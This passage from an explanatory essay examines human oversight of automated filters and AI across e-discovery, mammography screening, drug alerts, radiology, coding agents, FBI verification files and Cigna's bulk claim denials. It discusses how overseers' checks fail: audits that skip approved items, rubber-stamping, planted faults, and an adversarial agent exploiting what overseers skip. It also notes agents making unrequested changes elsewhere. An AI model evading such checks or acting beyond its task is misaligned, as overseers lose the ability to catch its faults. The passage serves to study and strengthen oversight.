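*Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) reduced this problem by using one expert's judgments throughout. Roger Christman, Virginia's senior state records archivist, had reviewed 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. At least two years later, he rejudged a sample of 2,798 without seeing his original decisions. He then made a third judgment on the 901 emails where his first two differed.

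The researchers used Christman's original answers to simulate a review in which software chose which emails he saw and when he could stop. Each cell in the table gives the result of his full review, followed by the result of the simulated selective review.

| Task | Emails to read | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find emails about the Virginia Tech shooting | 401,960 → 40,522 | 97% → 96% | 91% → 96% |
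| Find emails worth archiving | 381,819 → 332,410 | 89% → 90% | 84% → 89% |
| Find archived emails to keep closed | 146,594 → 38,048 | 98% → 95% | 75% → 80% |

Selective review would have found about as many relevant emails as full review, with better precision. It would have saved 90 per cent of the reading on the first task but only 13 per cent on the second, where Christman had judged more than a third of the emails relevant. Selective review saves the most work when relevant items are rare, as faults usually are in an AI agent's actions.

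The better precision may not have come from selection, because emails on which Christman and the software disagreed received a second judgment in the simulation that they had not received in his full review. His answers also varied. Of the emails he considered worth archiving in at least one of his first two readings, he chose only about 60 per cent both times.

### Language models as the filter

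In 2026 Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave compared a language model with a team of 24 reviewers on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. Keeling says in *Results Are In* that they deliberately chose difficult material. An older kind of learning software decided the order in which the team saw the documents. An expert independently judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's answers, the language model had 88 per cent recall and 29 per cent precision, while the team had 64 per cent recall and 39 per cent precision. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the model's review took 18 hours of human work, compared with 1,123 for the team's.

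Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that these recall figures measure different things. The human team could reject documents that the older software selected, but nobody screened the language model's selections. The table shows recall when both systems follow the same rule.

| Who makes the final decision | Older software | Language model |
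|---|---|---|
| Human team screens the software's selections | 64% | 60% |
| Software's selections stand | 97% | 88% |

The older software achieved 97 per cent only by selecting 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman also have their own method to promote. They report that it matched the language model after learning from 2,000 human judgments.

The same data can be used to test full review directly, because the team eventually judged the remaining 10,595 documents too. The expert considered 73 documents in the sample relevant. The software selected 71 of these, and the team recognised 47 of those 71. Over the whole collection, the team missed 34 per cent of the relevant documents, so it found about 48 of the 73. Reading the last quarter of the collection therefore helped the team find about one more relevant document in the sample, equivalent to perhaps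 45 in the whole collection.

The software had shown the reviewers most of the documents that the team missed. The reviewers read these documents but disagreed with the expert or overlooked something. Requiring them to read more documents would have done little about either problem.

Two other recent studies provide less evidence about selective review. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling and colleagues, reports that a language model had 89 per cent recall and 85 per cent precision on 1,600 documents. These scores were based on human reviewers' decisions, so the test could not show whether the model was more accurate than the reviewers. In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), who all worked for the legal software company Onit, had people and language models check legal invoices line by line. The best models scored 81 per cent on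 a combined measure of recall and precision, compared with 43 per cent for the best group of people. The study did not test which lines people should check.

### One radiologist or two

The best evidence for selective review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. The table combines these with earlier results from the same trial.

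| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who were wrongly called back | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Kohli (2026) reports in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers, while radiologists had 44 per cent less to read. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the difference in the share of cancers found was statistically significant and that the false alarm rate was the same in both groups.

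Cancers that appear between screenings are an important test because they include those that radiologists missed. The rates in HealthDay (2026) correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Numbers this small are compatible with anything from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 18 per cent, although some coverage presented the difference as a 12 per cent reduction. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure.

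The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found between screenings. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have gone undetected until the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. But ecancer reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer over the following two years.

The trial does not show that one radiologist is as good as two, because the AI examined every scan along with at least one radiologist. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, which may explain some of the additional cancers found. A hospital that cancelled half of its second readings at random would have neither these marks nor the AI's help in choosing which scans to read twice, and would probably find fewer cancers. To separate the effects of the marks and the targeting, researchers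 would need a group in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's marks.

Radiologists can also measure this filter's errors well. They can test it on old scans from women whose later diagnoses they know, and many of the cancers it misses eventually cause symptoms. Tumours don't adapt to avoid a second radiologist, whereas an adversary who knows what overseers skip can exploit that knowledge. The automated check of agent commands has a much shorter record, and some of its mistakes may never be discovered. An organisation that copied the MASAI design without knowing its own filter's errors could not expect the same results.

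### Auditing what people skipped and what they read

Finding out what a selective review misses requires checking a random sample of the skipped items, as Blair and Maron did. But that sample does not include relevant items that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. In the Redgrave study, the human team followed standard practice and sampled the documents that the process had set aside. Cameron reports that this check, which could not detect such errors, put recall at 100 per cent, although a sample of the whole collection put it at 64 per cent.

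The same could happen with an AI agent. If an organisation audits only the commands that its filter allowed automatically, it will miss dangerous commands that the filter sent to an overseer and the overseer approved. The audit should therefore draw from everything the agent did.

Auditors make mistakes too. When the Redgrave researchers showed their expert the language model's reasoning on 151 close calls, he changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant and six to borderline. He may have corrected real mistakes, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded him. The researchers asked him to reconsider only documents he had rejected, so we don't know whether the model's reasoning could also have led him to abandon correct decisions. Auditors should at least record their own judgment before they see the AI's explanation.

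Audits also need large samples when faults are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 300 of 10,000 unreviewed actions, chosen at random, and finds no faults. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, up to about 1 per cent of the actions, or 100, could still be faulty. If the auditor recognises only half of the faults, the limit doubles to 200. Blair and Maron made their samples more useful by drawing them from parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents. But they could not count what the searches had missed elsewhere, so their recall figure was only an upper limit.

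### Planting faults

Airports also test their screeners with planted threats. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and afterwards notifies screeners that the weapons were fictional. Managers can then measure how often screeners catch these weapons, which they could hardly do by auditing ordinary luggage because real bombs are so rare.

Undercover tests can assess the whole checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests showed that the checkpoints were failing but could not show whether regular testing makes screeners better.

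Planted faults could improve detection by making faults more common. In the earlier bell-curve example, the best threshold caught only 38 per cent of faults when 2 per cent of outputs were faulty. If planted faults raised the share to 10 per cent, the best threshold would fall from about 2.8 to 2.1. An overseer who adjusted to it would catch 64 per cent of faults, but the false alarm rate would rise from about 0.2 to 1.7 per cent. Among 1,000 real outputs, the overseer would catch about five more faults and reject about 14 more sound outputs.

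This calculation assumes that overseers care as much about missing a planted fault as about missing a real one. The earlier studies of baggage and breast screening gave mixed evidence for such a benefit.

Planted faults are a more dependable measure if there are enough of them. If an overseer catches 10 of 20, their true hit rate could be from about 30 to 70 per cent. With 100 planted faults, the margin of error shrinks to about 10 percentage points either way. An organisation can reach 100 sooner by pooling a team's results, though the average could hide one person who approves everything.

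The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. If every test is an obvious attempt to delete a database, overseers may learn to spot the tests and still miss a subtle change to a customer's permissions. Random audits can reveal this, because they would keep finding real faults that overseers had approved even as overseers caught a larger share of the planted ones.

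## Alerts, sign-offs and case reports from working systems

Hospital software records how doctors respond to thousands of real warnings, though hospitals rarely test doctors by planting dangerous prescriptions. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software compares the order with the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs. If it detects a possible problem, it displays an alert, which the doctor can override or address by changing the order. This reverses the roles in most AI oversight, since the software checks the person. But doctors face these alerts every working day, and can usually dismiss one as quickly as a programmer can dismiss an approval prompt.

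### How often doctors override alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of alerts about harmful drug interactions. Doctors overrode 79.8 per cent of these alerts on average, and between 55 and 96 per cent in individual studies. Like the approval rates for coding agents, these override rates do not measure how good the decisions were, because many alerts are not worth heeding.

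Researchers can learn more by having pharmacists or doctors read the patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, most of which used this method. In the studies with separate results for allergy alerts, the assessors judged at least 83 per cent of overrides appropriate. The patient had often already taken the drug without a reaction. For drug interaction alerts, the share judged appropriate ranged from none in one study to more than 80 per cent in two others.

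Doctors in different hospitals probably do not differ that much. Assessors in the same study usually agreed, but each research team used its own criteria. The most common reason doctors gave for overriding an alert was "will monitor", which one team might accept and another might doubt unless somebody did the monitoring.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* shows how poor the alerts themselves can be. The software in this study issued about one alert for every ten drug orders. Assessors examined 382 alerts about 20 drugs and considered only 7.3 per cent clinically relevant, so a doctor who overrode all of them without reading would have been right about 93 per cent of the time. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the software's other alerts may have been better.

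Doctors may pay more attention to alerts when a hospital removes the least useful ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined American primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors there accepted 40 per cent of drug interaction alerts, about twice the pooled average, although other differences between the practices and hospitals could explain this. But assessors reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 158 inappropriate. Some of these involved drug combinations that could damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

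Alerts can be useful even if doctors override four in five, because the fifth may prevent a serious mistake. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, nearly all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. But fewer of the studies measured what happened to patients, and changing prescriptions can have unexpected effects. In one hospital, an alert meant to shorten courses of antibiotics after heart surgery was followed by more infections.

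### An alert that almost blocked the order

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested whether requiring clinicians to respond to an alert would keep them from dismissing it too easily. The alerts concerned prescribing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with common anti-inflammatory painkillers, which increase the risk of bleeding when taken with it. Clinicians dropped the order after 25 per cent of the alerts that required a response and 28 per cent of ordinary ones, so the requirement had no apparent benefit.

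Brian Strom and colleagues published another trial the same year, of an alert that was much harder to dismiss. The alert concerned warfarin and an antibiotic that also makes bleeding more likely. According to Penn Medicine, the "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this system or to the hospitals' usual one, which relied on pharmacists to intervene.

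Clinicians went ten minutes without reordering the drug after 57.2 per cent of the 194 alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group, compared with 13.5 per cent of the 148 in the other group. If both groups would otherwise have behaved alike, the block stopped about 85 additional orders. But four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, some for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months, although none of the four came to harm. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the block would obviously work and that denying it to the other group would therefore be unethical.

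The researchers counted every dropped order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug, so their measure combined the hit rate with the false alarm rate. Because they did not report how many cases of bleeding the block prevented, nobody can tell whether it did more good than harm. But the trial shows that a strict rule can greatly change what people do. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist phone the prescriber, which costs more but gives the prescriber a chance to explain why a patient needs both drugs.

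### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites radiologists as an example of successful AI oversight, reporting that they overrode an AI tool on about 2 per cent of scans and were right nearly nine times in ten. The underlying study, from the New York hospital group Northwell Health, covered 32,501 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8 per cent of the scans. Specialists then reviewed all the disagreements. The table shows approximate scan counts calculated from the published percentages.

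| Disagreement | Scans | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw a clot, AI did not | 540 | 485 | 55 |
| AI saw a clot, radiologist did not | 175 | 150 | 25 |

The radiologists found about 485 clots that the AI had missed, or 15 per cent of the confirmed cases. This is strong evidence that the hospitals should not have relied on the AI alone, but weaker evidence that people are good at correcting an AI, because the radiologists had to read every scan anyway. In some of these "overrides", they may have reached their own conclusion without considering the AI's.

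More importantly, the specialists reviewed only the disagreements. If a radiologist accepted a wrong all-clear from the AI, the two agreed and no specialist reviewed the scan. The study therefore could not count the mistakes that automation bias would cause. The specialists' judgments may also be less certain than they look. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes an earlier conference presentation of the same scans, in which the AI was right in 23 per cent of disagreements, about twice the published figure.

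Radiologists may also disagree with an AI less as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans for the same condition at another hospital system, which gradually introduced an AI tool at eight sites. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the tool flagged in the first year, and 12 per cent by the second.

The radiologists may have learned from experience that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The developers also improved the tool's interface during the study, and the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Patient death rates hardly changed, which makes a disastrous decline in accuracy unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

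The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the mouse over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who did this for 8 per cent of alerts agreed with about 81 per cent of the clots the AI flagged, as did those who did it for 45 per cent. Radiologists in between agreed with 91 per cent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8 per cent group mostly bypassed the AI, while the 45 per cent group examined its findings closely. If so, a hospital could not tell from disagreement rates alone whether a radiologist was overseeing the AI or ignoring it.

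### Ignoring good advice

In Kenya, clinicians seem to have rejected an AI's advice too often. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial in 16 clinics. The 103 clinical officers in the trial, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, treated patients with or without help from a language model. The model displayed a red alert when it classified something in the officer's notes as a serious mistake.

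A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered the model's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases. The officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel judged the officers' response justified in only 28 per cent of cases. But it worked from records and may not have known everything the officers learned from their patients.

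Officers with the model wrote better notes, so an audit of their paperwork would have found an improvement. But treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of their patients, compared with 2.0 per cent of patients whose officers did not have the model. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the margin of error ran from a 45 per cent fall to an 8 per cent rise. The trial does not settle whether the model helped patients, or whether it would have helped more if the officers had followed its advice.

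Doctors may also stop asking for advice. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a four-week pilot in an emergency department. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but use fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the study. Each hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28 per cent. At that rate, a doctor with a 60 per cent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 10 per cent chance eight hours later.

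Yesil blames exhaustion, but doctors near the end of a shift may also have been finishing cases for which they needed no more advice, and the decline over four weeks could mean the novelty had worn off. They used the tool more for radiology consultations, which suggests they still chose when it was worth the effort. Andersson and colleagues found no clear change in Swedish nurses' ratings at the end of a shift, but those nurses had to rate every caller. Both results make sense if tired people give up optional work first. If the hospital had made the AI compulsory, its records would have shown constant use even if doctors had stopped reading the advice.

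### How developers oversee agents

Software developers have more freedom to decide how to oversee an AI agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent, often dividing it into small pieces. A few watched the agent while it worked, but most rarely did. Developers reviewed what the agent had produced after it finished.

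Much of this oversight takes place before the agent does anything, so a record of approvals would not show it. A developer who forbids deletions does not have to notice a dangerous delete command later. Planning in small pieces also makes the final review easier, because each change affects fewer files. But developers said that an agent asked to fix one mistake might make unnecessary changes elsewhere, so they had to review everything again.

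Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers used to make reviewing manageable:

- They judged the agent's plan instead of checking whether it had followed the plan.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know enough to judge its work.

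The researchers consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. Some are easier to defend than others. A test can catch a mistake that a tired reader would miss, but only if somebody thought to test for it. If the agent misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, the tests could repeat the misunderstanding. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, but both agents could make the same mistakes.

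Some developers did review everything. One said of serious projects, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." This developer expected colleagues to ask exactly how the code worked, a form of accountability known in advance. Another, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had used an agent to write a feature in it and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Both met a requirement to read every line, but the second had little basis for recognising a fault.

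The interviews describe how developers think about oversight but don't measure how many mistakes they catch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. Most of the 17 gave agents fairly small tasks, and people who let an agent work alone for hours may need to watch it more closely.

### The FBI's verification files

Some organisations try to prevent shortcuts by requiring proof for every statement. When the FBI asks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to monitor someone secretly, an agent must keep a file with a document supporting each fact in the application. A supervisor checks the file and signs a form. The FBI introduced these rules, called the Woods Procedures, in 2001, after the government admitted errors in about 75 earlier applications.

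The FBI had a rule meant to guarantee that somebody had checked everything in an application, but it failed seriously. In March 2020 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported on 29 applications from eight FBI field offices. The FBI could not find the files for four of them. The Inspector General compared the other 25 with their files and found apparent errors or poorly supported statements in every one, about 20 per application on average.

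The errors mattered less than their number suggests. According to the Inspector General's report of September 2021, the FBI and the Justice Department eventually told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications. The department considered four of them (about 2 per cent) material, meaning that they could have affected the court's decision. The department was judging its own applications, so it had a reason to be lenient. Still, a wrong date and a false accusation both break the rule that every fact must have support, so the number of violations is a poor measure of how many applications misled the court.

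The 2021 report also counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedures in the 29 applications, and about 180 missing or incomplete files among more than 7,000 applications. The FBI and the Justice Department had been inspecting some files themselves, but they told field offices in advance which ones. This gave agents time to find missing documents, so the inspections could not show what the files usually looked like.

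The procedures could also fail to catch omissions, even with better record-keeping. In 2019 the Inspector General had found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Several involved information in Page's favour that the FBI had left out. An agent can find a document to support every sentence in an application without noticing that an important sentence is missing. An overseer who checks every item in an AI's explanation could miss an important omission in the same way.

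### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. Software compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims that did not match the company's list of accepted combinations. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica noted that many states expect an insurer's doctor to consider a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds.

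Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the system helped speed up payment for routine procedures and that the reviews denied no one care because they took place after treatment. That is a fair point about harm, though patients could still be left with the bill. The timing of the reviews does not address the charge that doctors signed decisions they had not examined.

The company's process did not require doctors to study the medical record, and even a rested, conscientious doctor could not do so in 1.2 seconds, so fatigue is not needed to explain what happened. The signature made a decision by software look like a doctor's judgment, which is the danger Green warned of.

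The speed is good evidence of rubber-stamping, but it does not show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica described a patient who was billed about $350 for a vitamin D test and appealed until an outside reviewer found that the test had been necessary. Cigna had expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so successful appeals would reveal only some of the mistakes. Patients with the strongest cases may also have been the most likely to appeal.

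### Mistakes that nobody recorded

Investigators find failures more easily than successes. An FBI agent who could not support a statement might have deleted it before anyone else saw the application, leaving no error for the Inspector General to count. A doctor who learns from an alert may never order the same combination again, so the software has nothing to record. Investigators cannot tell from the surviving files whether these prevented mistakes are common or rare.

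Investigators also tend to look where they already suspect a problem. The Inspector General examined the 29 applications after finding serious failures in the Page case, and ProPublica wrote about Cigna because its practice was alarming. Neither investigation can show how often sign-off rules fail in other organisations. Similarly, hospitals' own reports of checklist use could not show what surgical teams did.

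We also don't know what would have happened without the rules. The 75 applications with errors from before the Woods Procedures can't usefully be compared with the later 29, because nobody examined the two groups in the same way. If Cigna's doctors had read the files, they might have overturned many denials or almost none. The FBI could measure the effect of its rule by keeping each draft from before the agent assembles the supporting documents, then having independent reviewers count the material errors in the draft and in the final application. Cigna could have tested the effect of reading the files by giving a random sample of the same claims to doctors with enough time to read them.
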